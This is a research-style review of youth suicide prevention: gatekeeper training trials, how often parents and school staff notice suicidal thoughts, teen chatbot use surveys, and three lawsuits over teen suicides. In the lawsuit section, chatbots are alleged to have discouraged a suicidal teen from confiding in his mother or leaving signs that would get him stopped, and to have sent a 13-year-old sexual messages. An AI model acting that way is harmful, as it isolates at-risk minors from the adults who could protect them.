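In the South Australian study, only about a quarter of students said they would go to a teacher about a mental health problem, while about 80% would go to a close family member, so parents might be better people to train. Morgan, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Does Mental Health First Aid training improve the mental health*, tested this with 384 Australian parents of children aged 12 to 15. They assigned half to the 14-hour Youth Mental Health First Aid course and half to a 15-hour physical first aid course.

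The design has several strengths. Parents in both groups learned something useful, so nobody had to wait for the mental health course and the researchers could follow both groups for years. Interviewers phoned the parent and the teenager separately, without knowing which course the family had been offered.

However, the trial was much too small. The researchers had wanted 990 families, enough to include about 128 teenagers with a mental health problem. Only 32 teenagers reported one at the one-year follow-up, and 32 again at two years. Many parents could not commit to a two-day course, and 30% of those assigned to the mental health course did not complete it. Teenagers who were in difficulty at the start were also more likely to drop out.

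Neither follow-up found a significant difference in how many teenagers probably had a mental health problem, or in how well their parents supported them. On a separate measure, 36% of teenagers in the mental health group reported high distress at one year, against 17% in the first aid group. That difference was significant but had disappeared by two years, so it may well be due to chance. *Long-term effects of Youth Mental Health First Aid training* (2020) reports results for the 118 teenagers reached after three years. By their own answers, four of 69 in the mental health group and five of 49 in the first aid group probably had a mental health problem. After adjusting for where each group began, the odds ratio was 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.41.

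Read literally, this result means the course might have removed nearly all such problems or made them 40% more likely. For whether a teenager with a problem felt very well supported by their mother, the odds ratio was 2.80, with an interval from 0.11 to 72.56. An interval that wide is close to having no data. It is a misreading to cite the trial as proof that training parents fails, or to cite the 0.16 as a success.

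Two other results were statistically significant at three years. Parents in the mental health group still knew more about young people's mental health problems, and teenagers in that group rated their parents' general support higher, by about a third of a standard deviation. Morgan and colleagues warn that the teenagers' rating may be a chance finding, since they tested many outcomes. If the effect is real, it matters for oversight because teenagers who feel supported may be more willing to tell a parent what is going on, including what a chatbot has been saying.

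### County comparisons in the United States

None of these trials was large enough to detect an effect on suicide deaths. About 7 in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 died by suicide each year in the late 2000s. To reliably detect a one-fifth reduction, a trial would need to follow more than five million young people in each group for a year. Researchers have instead studied deaths by comparing places that ran prevention programmes with places that did not.

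The Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Act funds the best-studied programme through federal grants for youth suicide prevention. Communities that receive the money choose their own activities, so Goldston and Walrath describe a varied collection of programmes in *The Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Act* (2023). Gatekeeper training has been the most common activity.

Walrath, Garraza and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith youth suicide prevention program*, compared counties that held grant-funded gatekeeper training with similar counties that held none. They identified similar counties using propensity scores, which are estimates of the probability that a county would get the programme, given characteristics such as its earlier death rates. Comparing counties with similar scores removes differences in the characteristics used in the estimate, but not in those the researchers had no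 data on.

In the year after training, the trained counties had 1.33 fewer suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24. That is nearly a fifth of the national rate at the time, a large effect for a programme based on short courses.

A second study, *Effect of the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Suicide Prevention Program* (Garraza, Walrath and colleagues, 2015), compared suicide attempts in 466 counties that had the programme and 1,161 that did not, using survey answers from about 141,000 people. The programme counties had 4.9 fewer attempts per 1,000 people aged 16 to 23 in the following year (interval 1.8 to 8.0). The study found no sign of a longer-lasting difference.

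The SEYLE estimate for staff training, four or five fewer attempts per 1,000, is about the same size. The ages and programmes differ, and SEYLE left out pupils with earlier attempts, so the match may be a coincidence. The two studies seem to disagree because only one result was statistically significant, but much of that difference comes from how many people each study could count.

### How long the reduction lasts

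A longer study, *Long-term impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (Godoy Garraza, Kuiper and colleagues, 2019), followed counties through 2015 and found a longer-lasting effect on deaths. According to SPRC's summary, youth suicide rates in programme counties were 0.9 per 100,000 lower than in comparison counties one year after the programme began, and still lower after two years.

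Counties that had the programme for several consecutive years saw a bigger reduction in deaths. ACAMH's *Long-term youth suicide prevention programs can have sustained effects* reports that one year of the programme was associated with a total of 3.32 fewer deaths per 100,000 young people over four years, and four consecutive years with a total of 13.3 fewer over seven years.

The second figure is almost exactly four times the first, and so are both ends of its confidence interval (6.49 and 20.11, compared with 1.62 and 5.03). A statistical model would produce this pattern if it assumed that every extra year adds the same benefit. In that case, the 13.3 is a projection from the yearly effect, and is weaker evidence for keeping programmes going than it appears, because it gives a county little information about whether its fourth year of training will do as much good as its first.

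### What a comparison without randomisation leaves open

Because grants aren't assigned at random, a county with an active health department may be more likely to win one, and may also hire school psychologists in the same year. If so, a comparison of counties could credit the grant with lives that the psychologists saved.

The researchers also looked at outcomes that a youth suicide programme should not change. They found no significant difference in adult suicides or in young people's deaths from other causes. In the study of attempts, they found no significant difference among people older than 23. This is a good check for broader causes, such as an improving local economy or better emergency care, which would probably have affected some of these groups too. It cannot rule out another effort aimed specifically at young people, such as the psychologists.

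Even if the grants caused the whole reduction, gatekeeper training may not have caused it, because the same counties could also run screening, crisis hotlines, awareness campaigns and work to link schools with services. Walrath said in an interview that the study of attempts was not well suited to showing which components worked better than others (*Youth Suicide Can Be Decreased With Comprehensive Prevention Program*, 2015).

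Laws that require only the training offer a cruder test. *Associations between youth suicide rates and state school personnel suicide prevention training* compared US states by whether and when they required school staff to train. It found no link between these requirements and changes in youth suicide rates from 2007–09 to 2016–18. The researchers rightly warn against concluding that training is ineffective. Some states required it only for counselors, while others required it for everyone from teachers to food service staff, and a requirement doesn't show how much anyone learned. States where youth suicide rates are rising may also be quicker to pass such laws, which would make the laws look ineffective even if they helped.

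### Whether there was anywhere to refer students

In *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program*, Paul Quinnett (2023) of the QPR Institute acknowledges that gatekeeper training relies, after a referral, on mental health services that are often missing, understaffed or poorly trained in suicide risk. Morgan and colleagues write of their parent trial that Mental Health First Aid does not treat anyone, so whether a teenager gets better depends on the professional help that follows.

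Access to services may explain part of the difference in results between designs. SEYLE and the Mental Health First Aid trials mostly added training to existing services. The Garrett Lee Smith grants could pay for both training and better links to services, so a referral in counties that received them may have been more likely to lead to care.

However, the grants seem to have done the most good in rural areas, according to National Academies slides on the programme's results, and rural counties often have the fewest professionals. According to SPRC's summary of their study of deaths, Walrath and colleagues speculated that gatekeepers may have been especially effective where professional support was "less available, accessible, or socially acceptable".

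Talking with a trained neighbour may itself help, most of all where there is no other help. Or the grants may have brought new services to places that lacked them. A school with no counselor should train its staff anyway if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it should find a counselor before training anyone to refer. The county studies can't separate the two explanations because they did not measure each component separately.

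### ASIST in a First Nations community

A small Canadian trial raises a different concern about how the training affects gatekeepers. In *Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention in first nations community members*, Sareen, Isaak and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned people living on a reserve to two days of ASIST or to a two-day resilience retreat that did not focus on suicide. The trial measured outcomes for the trainees, not for young people they might later help.

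ASIST had no significant effect on any outcome, and there was a trend towards more suicidal thoughts among those who took it. The trial is weak evidence that ASIST doesn't work, and even weaker evidence that it does harm, because with 31 people in one group and 24 in the other it could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. *The need for a culturally tailored gatekeeper training intervention*, a review of such programmes for Indigenous people, also notes that the trial may have been too small.

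The possible harm still deserves a proper test, because many gatekeepers have known someone who died by suicide. The study of state training laws cites research in which school staff who had lost a student to suicide were significantly distressed and much more reluctant to act as gatekeepers. Researchers at the University of Manitoba registered another trial of ASIST in First Nations communities, but MedPath lists it as withdrawn.

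## What parents and school staff notice compared with what young people report

Even well-trained adults can act only on what they notice, and most of the training trials did not measure how much adults notice. Several other studies have measured this for suicidal thoughts by separately asking a young person and an adult who knows them the same question, then comparing their answers. Most of the evidence on chatbot use comes from surveys that report parents and young people as two groups, and group figures can hide a lot of disagreement within families.

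### Parents and suicidal thoughts

In *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents’ Suicidal Thoughts*, Jones, Boyd and colleagues (2019) compared the answers of 5,137 adolescents aged 11 to 17 with those of one adult each, nearly always a parent or step-parent. They recruited the families through a large children's health care network in Philadelphia. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Parents Often Unaware of Adolescents’ Suicidal Ideation, Study Shows* (2019), the adolescents answered "Have you ever thought about killing yourself?" and a second question about whether they had ever thought a lot about death. Each adult answered the same two questions about the adolescent.

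Half of the parents whose child reported thoughts of suicide did not know about them. Among parents whose child reported repeated thoughts of death, 76% did not know. When parents said that their child had thought about suicide, 48% of the adolescents denied it.

About 8% of the adolescents reported suicidal thoughts and about 8% of the parents reported them on their child's behalf, according to HealthDay's *Parents often unaware of kids' suicidal thoughts* (2019). Together, these figures give a rough picture of 100 families:

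| | Parent says yes | Parent says no |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescent says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Adolescent says no | 4 | 88 |

The share of cases parents detected depends on whose answers are treated as correct. If the adolescent's answer is always right, parents detected four of eight cases, a sensitivity of 50%. If parents were also right when they reported suicidal thoughts that the adolescent denied, 12 adolescents in 100 had thought about suicide, and parents knew about eight of them. Parents therefore detected at most two thirds of cases, because some of the 88 adolescents for whom neither person reported suicidal thoughts may have hidden them from everyone.

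Parent and child gave the same answer about suicidal thoughts in 92 families out of 100, mostly because such thoughts are rare. If every parent had answered at random, saying yes 8% of the time, about 85 pairs in 100 would still have matched. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Jones and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for suicidal thoughts, which they call moderate, and 0.17 for thoughts of death, which they call low.

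Parents' and adolescents' reports agreed better when the adolescent had previously had psychiatric treatment, as expected, since parents usually learn about a problem before or during treatment. This means parents knew less about the adolescents who had not yet been treated, who are the ones a gatekeeper is supposed to find.

The word "ever" in the questions makes parents look somewhat worse at noticing suicidal thoughts than they may be. A 16-year-old who briefly considered suicide at 12 and told nobody counts as a case the parent missed, although there may be nothing to act on now. *Parent-Adolescent Agreement and Adverse Outcomes*, a thesis, cites a 2009 study by Klaus and colleagues in which 37% of parents were unaware of their child's suicidal thoughts from the past month. That is lower than the figure for "ever", but the families studied also differed, so it does not prove that parents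 are better at noticing recent thoughts.

### Smaller studies of matched pairs

Two smaller studies that also matched each parent with their own child found similar gaps. *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents* used a clinical sample of 34 families. Of the 23 parents whose child reported suicidal thoughts or behavior, 13 reported it too, a sensitivity of 57%. Two of the other 11 parents reported a problem that their child did not, which gives a specificity of 82%. (Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom a person or program correctly leaves unflagged.)

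The other paper, *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth*, compared Latino young people in the United States with their caregivers. In 5.0% of pairs, both reported that the young person had thought of killing themselves, and in 8.3% only the young person did. So when a young person reported these thoughts, about six in ten caregivers did not. That share could easily have been 40% or 80%, because the percentages suggest a sample of roughly 120 pairs, in which 8.3% is about ten families. The kappa of 0.43 is still close to the one from Philadelphia.

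A mother who hears from a chatbot company that her son may be suicidal will presumably ask him, and he may say no. His denial would be weak evidence that the alert was wrong. The studies don't show how often adolescents deny being suicidal when a parent asks, because those in Philadelphia were answering an interviewer. In an editorial on the Philadelphia study, two San Francisco clinicians called for research into why adolescents deny symptoms and whether those who do are more likely to attempt suicide.

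### School staff and a screening questionnaire

School staff see a student for fewer hours than a parent does, but they can compare that student with hundreds of others. Scott, Wilcox and colleagues (2009), in *School-based screening to identify at-risk students not already known to school professionals*, tested how much staff notice in seven high schools in the New York area. In the early 1990s, 1,729 students completed the Columbia Suicide Screen, a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and related problems, and 489 screened positive.

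Researchers then gave a diagnostic interview to 641 students, including some who had screened negative, to establish who had a significant mental health problem. Separately, staff chosen by each principal said whether they were concerned about each student's emotional well-being, without knowing the screening results or diagnoses.

| Who identified the student | Students with a significant problem | Students without one |
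|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 34% | 9.1% |
| Staff only | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| Both | 34.9% | 5.5% |
| Neither | 18.3% | 61.3% |

Staff missed more of the students who had a problem than the questionnaire did, and they raised more false alarms. With the rows combined, staff were concerned about 48% of the students who had a problem, while the questionnaire identified 69%. Staff were also concerned about 30% of the students who had no problem, compared with 15% for the questionnaire.

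The screening figures imply that about a quarter of all the students had a significant problem. In a school of 1,000 students with that rate, the two methods would work out roughly as follows:

| | Identified | Have a problem | Do not | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 341 | 120 | 221 | 35% |
| Questionnaire | 282 | 172 | 110 | 61% |

Staff concern still has some value, since students they worried about were more likely than average to have a problem, and staff identified about 42% of the troubled students whom the questionnaire missed. A school that used both staff concern and the questionnaire would find about 82% of students with a problem, but it would also flag about 39% of those without one. That would mean many unnecessary conversations for a counselor who already has several hundred students.

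The study was in some ways an easy test for the staff. According to Reuters Health, they were counselors, nurses and disciplinary staff rather than a cross-section of teachers, so they were the people most likely to hear about a student in trouble. A researcher also asked them about every student by name, which nobody does on an ordinary school day. A teacher who is a bit worried about a student may never mention it unless asked. However, the study measured significant mental health problems in general, which may be easier or harder to notice than suicidal thoughts alone.

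*The Columbia TeenScreen Program*, an article on the screening programme that grew out of this work, gives figures specifically for suicidal thoughts and attempts, from a test with about 2,000 high school students. Of the students with recent suicidal thoughts, 26% were known by school staff to have significant problems and were receiving help, as were 50% of those with a past attempt. These figures leave out students whose problems the school knew about but who were getting no help, so staff may have known about more than 26% of the students with recent suicidal thoughts.

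The questionnaire did better than the staff, even though it relied only on what students chose to report. Many students evidently wrote on the form what no adult at school had noticed. Typing to a chatbot is similar in that the student doesn't see anyone react, but students who know a school will read their answers may be more guarded than those who think a conversation is private.

### Referrals in the Georgia district

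Noticing is only useful if a referral follows. In the Georgia district where the QPR trial took place, 6% to 7% of secondary students reported a suicide attempt, according to Wyman and colleagues, while staff made about 200 crisis referrals a year. At that rate, between about 3,300 and 3,900 of the 55,000 students in the trial's 32 schools would have reported an attempt, and the number of referrals was about 5% of that.

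The 5% ratio cannot be read as the share of students with a suicide attempt whom the schools referred, because nobody matched the referrals to the survey answers. Some of the 200 students may have had suicidal thoughts but never made an attempt, in which case the true share is below 5%. Some students who had made an attempt may already have been in treatment through their families or a hospital and not have needed a school referral. The ratio also depends on how far back the reported attempts went, since the referrals cover a single year. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for the true share to be one a school could accept, and this district already had a working referral system.

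The students' attitudes may explain part of the gap. Besides asking whether they would talk to a counselor if life overwhelmed them, the researchers asked what they expected from doing so:

| | Students with a suicide attempt | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Would talk to a counselor | 18% | 38% |
| Believe a counselor could help | 22% | 47% |
| Think friends would want them to talk to an adult | 35% | 45% |
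| Think family would want them to talk to an adult | 36% | 53% |

In both groups, the share who would talk to a counselor is not far below the share who think a counselor could help. So doubt that a counselor could help may be a bigger obstacle than embarrassment or not knowing where to go. The survey can't show why students have this doubt. Some may have tried a counselor after their attempt and found it useless, while others may have been too hopeless to expect help from anyone.

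Only about a third of the students who had attempted suicide thought their family would want them to tell an adult. Training staff to spot warning signs does not change this. Alerts to parents also call for caution, since many of these teenagers may expect a bad reaction at home, whether or not they are right.

### Whether parents know about chatbot use

The most basic thing a parent can notice about chatbots is whether their child uses one. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did. Another 18% of parents said their teenager did not, and about three in ten were not sure.

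Pew's totals for parents and teenagers, which differ by 13 percentage points, mean that between 20% and 77% of teenage chatbot users had a parent who did not know about their use. The range is wide because Pew did not publish how often each parent's answer matched their own teenager's, although its polling partner had recruited the teenagers through their parents. If every parent who said yes was right, 13 of the 64 teenage users in every 100 families had a parent who did not know, or 20% of users. If parents and teenagers disagreed as much as the totals allow, the figure was 77%. The true figure is probably much nearer to 20%, because a parent who says yes has usually seen the chatbot in use.

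In the Philadelphia study, about 8% of adolescents reported having suicidal thoughts, and about 8% of parents reported that their child had them. But half of the parents whose children reported suicidal thoughts did not know about them. Publishing only the totals would have hidden this gap.

Surveys that questioned parents and children in separate samples are even weaker evidence. Education Week (2026) reports on two. In a February 2026 survey of 1,511 parents of public school students, 56% believed their children used AI chatbots, and 85% wanted companies to alert parents to harmful or illegal talk. In 2025, Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, found that 67% of minors had used a chatbot or AI companion. The 11-point difference could come from parents not knowing about their children's use, or from differences in the surveys' wording, ages and dates.

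In a March press release, Common Sense Media (2026) says that children use AI more than their parents realize. It reports that more than two thirds of the children use AI regularly, compared with under half of the parents. These figures compare children's use with parents' own use and don't measure what parents know about their children's use.

Parents who know that their teenager uses ChatGPT may still not know what the teenager says to it. Just over half of the parents in Pew's survey said they had talked with their teenager about chatbots, and about four in ten said they had not. Parents with higher incomes were more likely to have done so (56%, compared with 43% of parents in households earning less than $30,000).

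Teenagers who use a chatbot for comfort have some reason not to tell their parents. Only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their child getting emotional support or advice from one, while about eight in ten would be comfortable with them using it to search for information. In lower-income households, three in ten parents were comfortable with the chatbot giving emotional support or advice.

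### Which uses parents describe

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of what parents and teenagers describe, based on posts on Reddit, a website of discussion forums. The researchers collected every post from January 2023 to mid-July 2026 in six forums for parents and two for teenagers, more than three million posts. They used keyword searches and then a language model to narrow these to 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions. The term covers apps built for social or romantic conversation, such as Character.AI, and general chatbots used in the same way.

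Three researchers developed a list of 20 themes by reading posts. The team then compared a language model's labels with human ones on a sample of 100 posts before using the model to label all 1,628. A post could have several themes or none.

Teenagers described emotional support more often than any other benefit, in 27% of their posts, but parents described it as a benefit in only 5% of theirs. Parents raised sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content more often than any other risk, in 47% of their posts, compared with 6% for teenagers. The two groups nearly agreed on attachment and dependence.

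Berkane and colleagues attribute this pattern to what someone outside the conversation can see. A parent may notice a use because it leaves a trace outside the chat, such as a light on at two in the morning, or because it stands out when the parent reads the chat, as an explicit message does. A conversation about a fight with a friend leaves no such trace and looks unremarkable even to a parent who opens the log.

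| Theme | Leaves a trace outside the chat | Stands out in the chat | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment and dependence, as a risk | Yes | Not necessarily | 19% | 16% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | Usually not | Yes | 6% | 47% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | No | No | 27% | 5% |

Two other results fit this explanation. Teenagers named a companion app in 49% of their posts and parents in 24% of theirs, while both named general chatbots about equally often. PolyBuzz was the one companion app that parents named more often than teenagers did, and nearly all of the parents' posts naming it were about having just found it on a child's phone. Parents seem to learn which app their child uses after something has gone wrong.

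Parents' responses to chatbots also depend on what they can see. They described restricting access in 39% of posts and supervising in 37%, mostly by reading chat logs, but taking part in the conversation in only 3%. One parent searched a child's phone after an incident of self-harm and found a companion app on it. Another knew that their daughter was deleting her chats, which prevents supervision through chat logs.

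A disclosure of suicidal thoughts falls between these cases. Anyone who read the conversation would notice it, but there may be no sign of it elsewhere, so a parent who never opens the log is no more likely to notice than the parents in Philadelphia were. Some teenagers on the forums were clearly in this position. One asked, while a chatbot was out of service, how they were supposed to hold back thoughts of killing themselves.

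### Weaknesses of the Reddit comparison

The comparison uses only 139 posts from parents, against 1,489 from teenagers. The parents' 5% figure for emotional support comes from seven posts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 10%. The model's labels for this benefit also agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa of 0.57).

The parents who post on such forums are not typical either. They mostly post to ask for help, often after a shock, so the 47% can't be read as a share of families. They are also not the parents of these teenagers, and many were writing about much younger children.

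The comparison may also be skewed because the researchers included any post that mentioned a companion app, even if it only complained that the app was down. If teenagers wrote more posts of that kind, all of their percentages would be lower as a result. Counting only posts that raised some risk (31% of the teenagers' posts and 69% of the parents') narrows the gap in sexual content. It appears in about 21% of those posts by teenagers and 68% of those by parents, so parents raised it about three times as often, rather than seven times. Among posts that described some benefit, the gap in emotional support also narrows, to 68% for teenagers and 17% for parents.

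The figures for emotional support also do not separate noticing a use from approving of it. Parents mentioned emotional support as a use in 19% of their posts, compared with 31% for teenagers. This gap is much smaller than the one between the 5% and 27% that mentioned it as a benefit. So some parents knew about this use but did not count it as a benefit, as Pew's survey would lead one to expect. Others were responding to news reports about a teenager's suicide rather than to anything their own child had done.

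Visibility is a plausible explanation, but a simpler one is that parents post about what frightens them, and sexual messages frighten them more than a chat about a friend. The two explanations are hard to separate using forum posts. A better test would be to ask teenagers what they use chatbots for, ask their parents what they know about it, and compare each teenager's answers with their own parents' answers, as Jones and colleagues did for suicidal thoughts.

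The Reddit study's most useful finding for oversight is that parents who read the logs do find sexual conversations, which may not show in a young person's behavior. Growing dependence is noticeable without reading the logs, though parents mostly noticed the long hours and said less about the attachment behind them.

### What young people tell adults

If adults rarely see harmful conversations, they depend on young people to mention them. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is one of the few surveys to ask whether they do. It covered 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and did not question parents. Of those who had used a chatbot, 17% said it had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for someone their age. The last time this happened, 33% of this group told a trusted adult, 53% did not, and the rest preferred not to say.

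That is about 140 young people, so the 33% could be off by about eight points either way. The figure probably overstates how often adults hear about harmful conversations, because the question covers only what the young person felt was wrong. A boy who enjoys a sexual roleplay, or a girl who is glad that a chatbot agrees with her about skipping meals, might report nothing.

Parents are unlikely to overhear such a conversation. Of the young people who used AI, 78% did so on their own phone, tablet or computer, rising to 94% at ages 16 and 17. Only 26% used a shared family device, but this rose to 37% among 9-to-12-year-olds, so parents have a somewhat better chance of overhearing a younger child.

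Parents could also make it easier for a child to come to them by talking about AI use. In the same survey, 56% of young people said a parent had talked with them about using AI safely. A similar share of parents in Pew's survey said they talked about chatbots, but both figures depend on what counts as a talk. Berkane and colleagues cite a study in which only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months. Even among children who used AI daily, about a third told Common Sense Media they had never had a talk about safety.

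Most young people prefer to confide in a person. When asked where they would first take their feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. This makes it less alarming that 37% of AI users had discussed their feelings with AI at some point. Most of them seem to talk to chatbots as well as to the people in their lives.

Unhappy and lonely young people are more likely to turn to a chatbot first. It would be the first choice of 14% of those who often felt lonely, and of 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. Most unhappy young people would still go to a person first, but those who most need an adult's attention are also the most likely to bypass adults. Suicidal students in Georgia showed the same pattern in their attitudes long before chatbots existed.

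### Teachers' training on AI

*Hand in hand*, a report by the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on a survey of US teachers, students and parents about the 2024–25 school year. Only 11% of the teachers had received training in how to respond if a student's use of AI might be harming their well-being, according to K-12 Dive.

Schools had paid more attention to other aspects of AI. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports that about half of the teachers had received some training or information about AI from someone at their school. In Common Sense Media's survey, 73% of students said their school had told them what they should and should not use AI for in schoolwork, and 56% said it had discussed how to use AI safely.

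In November 2026, Rubin reported in *Survey*, an article for the education news site EdSurge, that four in ten teachers had had no AI training. If the questions were comparable, that suggests more teachers have had training since 2024–25. But a teacher can take a course on lesson planning with AI without learning anything about how to help a student who confides in a chatbot every night.

In the same survey, one student in five reported that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI, according to a press release from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Because the question includes acquaintances, one student's relationship could lead to dozens of yes answers in a school. The share of students in such relationships could therefore be far below 20%, and a teacher cannot use the figure to estimate how many to expect in a class.

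Half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher, and 38% found it easier to talk to AI than to their parents. These opinions don't establish that students confide less in adults, since a student who finds a chatbot easier to talk to may still tell a parent what matters. But in the Georgia trial, the gains from training came mostly from staff who already talked with students about distress. If AI in the classroom does weaken students' relationships with teachers, training the other 89% of teachers may achieve less than it once would have.

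## Court cases: what the adults knew and what the software had recorded

Surveys can show how many parents miss something, but not how they miss it. Three lawsuits over teenagers' deaths come closer to showing how, because the families' lawyers could compare chat histories with what the parents remember. All three teenagers died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. Adam Raine, 16, used ChatGPT, while Sewell Setzer, 14, and Juliana Peralta, 13, used Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters.

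Most of the detail comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint gives one side's account, supported by evidence that side chose, and no trial has tested any of these three. The parties agree that the deaths occurred but dispute whether the companies are responsible for them.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for homework, and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, alleges that he brought up suicide with the chatbot in December 2024 and told it about four attempts within two weeks in March and April 2025. It also alleges that he told the chatbot nobody else knew.

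He seems to have wanted somebody to know. After the second attempt he wrote that he had tried to show his mother a mark it had left, and that she had said nothing. Three days later he described a difficult talk with her about his mental health, and ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. If the transcripts are complete on this point, the chatbot argued against telling anyone, which is the only step that bypasses the first two links of the chain.

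The only account of the moment with the mark is what he typed that day. His mother may remember it differently, or not at all, and a parent who isn't looking for an injury can easily miss one. The family found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death.

The software had much more to go on. Edelson and colleagues say that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for risk, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm:

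| | Messages |
|---|---|
| Flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Scored above 50% confidence | 181 |
| Scored above 90% confidence | 23 |

The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age and his statement that the chatbot was his "primary lifeline". According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

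The lawyers could have calculated those scores after he died by running his chat history through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If so, the scores show what the software could detect, but not what anyone at OpenAI could have seen at the time. They also come from one boy who was in danger. An alarm set at 90% would have gone off 23 times for him, but his scores don't show how often it would have gone off for teenagers writing horror stories.

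The last image he sent, a few hours before his death, scored 0%. Anyone who had read the previous month's messages would have understood it at once, so a program that scores each item separately can miss the most urgent one. The complaint also cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model he used. It responded correctly to requests for self-harm instructions every time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in longer dialogues. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

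OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court, the company says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It also says he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's original complaint quoted selected parts of chats that need more context. The family's lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of the company to shift liability.

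The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. The complaint itself describes ChatGPT's "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", and it quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which was before ChatGPT existed. The two sides disagree about how much the suggestions helped while the conversation continued.

In its answer, OpenAI also says that Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted, and that they had ignored him. OpenAI offers this in its defence, and it may be accurate. His "cries for help" could also include silently leaning towards his mother, which is easy to miss. Either way, OpenAI's servers held both his statements that he was suicidal and his statement that the people around him had not responded. A school counselor who heard both from a student would do more than send him back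 to the same people. OpenAI had no parental alert to send at the time because it introduced parental controls only in September 2025.

The case is still open. In February, the Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

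### Sewell Setzer

The adults around Sewell Setzer noticed many changes in him. He started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died in February 2024. Between those dates, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, he quit the junior varsity basketball team, his grades fell, and he shut himself in his room instead of spending time with his family. His parents found him a tutor and a therapist. They also took his phone away, but according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen’s suicide*, the lawsuit says he sneaked it back or found other devices.

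His mother, Megan Garcia, saw how absorbed he was in his phone and asked who he was talking to. He told her it was "just an AI bot" and not a person, and she felt relieved, she later said in an interview quoted by Fortune. Her relief was sensible in 2023, because parents had heard for years about strangers who approach children online. She learned how far his relationship with the bot had gone when she read the messages after his death.

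Four of the five links held, at least in form. He showed signs, his parents noticed, his mother asked, and they referred him to a therapist, who was the help at the end of the chain. But his parents didn't know about the relationship, so the therapist would have learned of it only from him. The weak point was the third link. When his mother asked, he answered honestly, and the conversation ended because nothing in his answer sounded dangerous.

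Training could more plausibly have helped in this case than in the other two. A parent who had been told that some teenagers form romantic attachments to chatbots might have asked the teenager what he and the chatbot talked about, though he might have lied.

What Character.AI's systems recorded is much less clear than in the Raine case. Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations representing his parents, alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, no meaningful safeguard activated and the chatbot steered him back to the subject. If the allegation is true, the company held a 14-year-old's written disclosure of suicidal thoughts while his parents were paying a therapist to find out what was wrong.

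Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that the US Constitution protects its chatbots' output as speech. The judge refused in May 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. The refusal established no facts, because at that stage the judge assumes the complaint is true and decides only whether it would amount to a legal claim. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in principle to settle her case along with others from Colorado, New York and Texas. A settlement doesn't establish facts either, so her account of those months will probably never be tested at trial.

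### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta's parents told CBS News that they carefully monitored her life online and off, but they had never heard of Character.AI. After she died in 2023, police searched her phone and found the app open to a romantic conversation. "I didn't know I needed to look for it," her mother, Cynthia Montoya, said. Montoya went through the chat records and found that the chatbots had sent her daughter sexually explicit messages.

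The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) describes an honor-roll student whose teachers used to phone her mother to praise her, once for rescuing a friend from bullies and once for helping a substitute teacher in distress. Her teachers were paying attention, but a kind, successful 13-year-old who feels isolated may show none of the decline that schools' warning lists describe. The public accounts don't show whether the failure was in the first link or the second.

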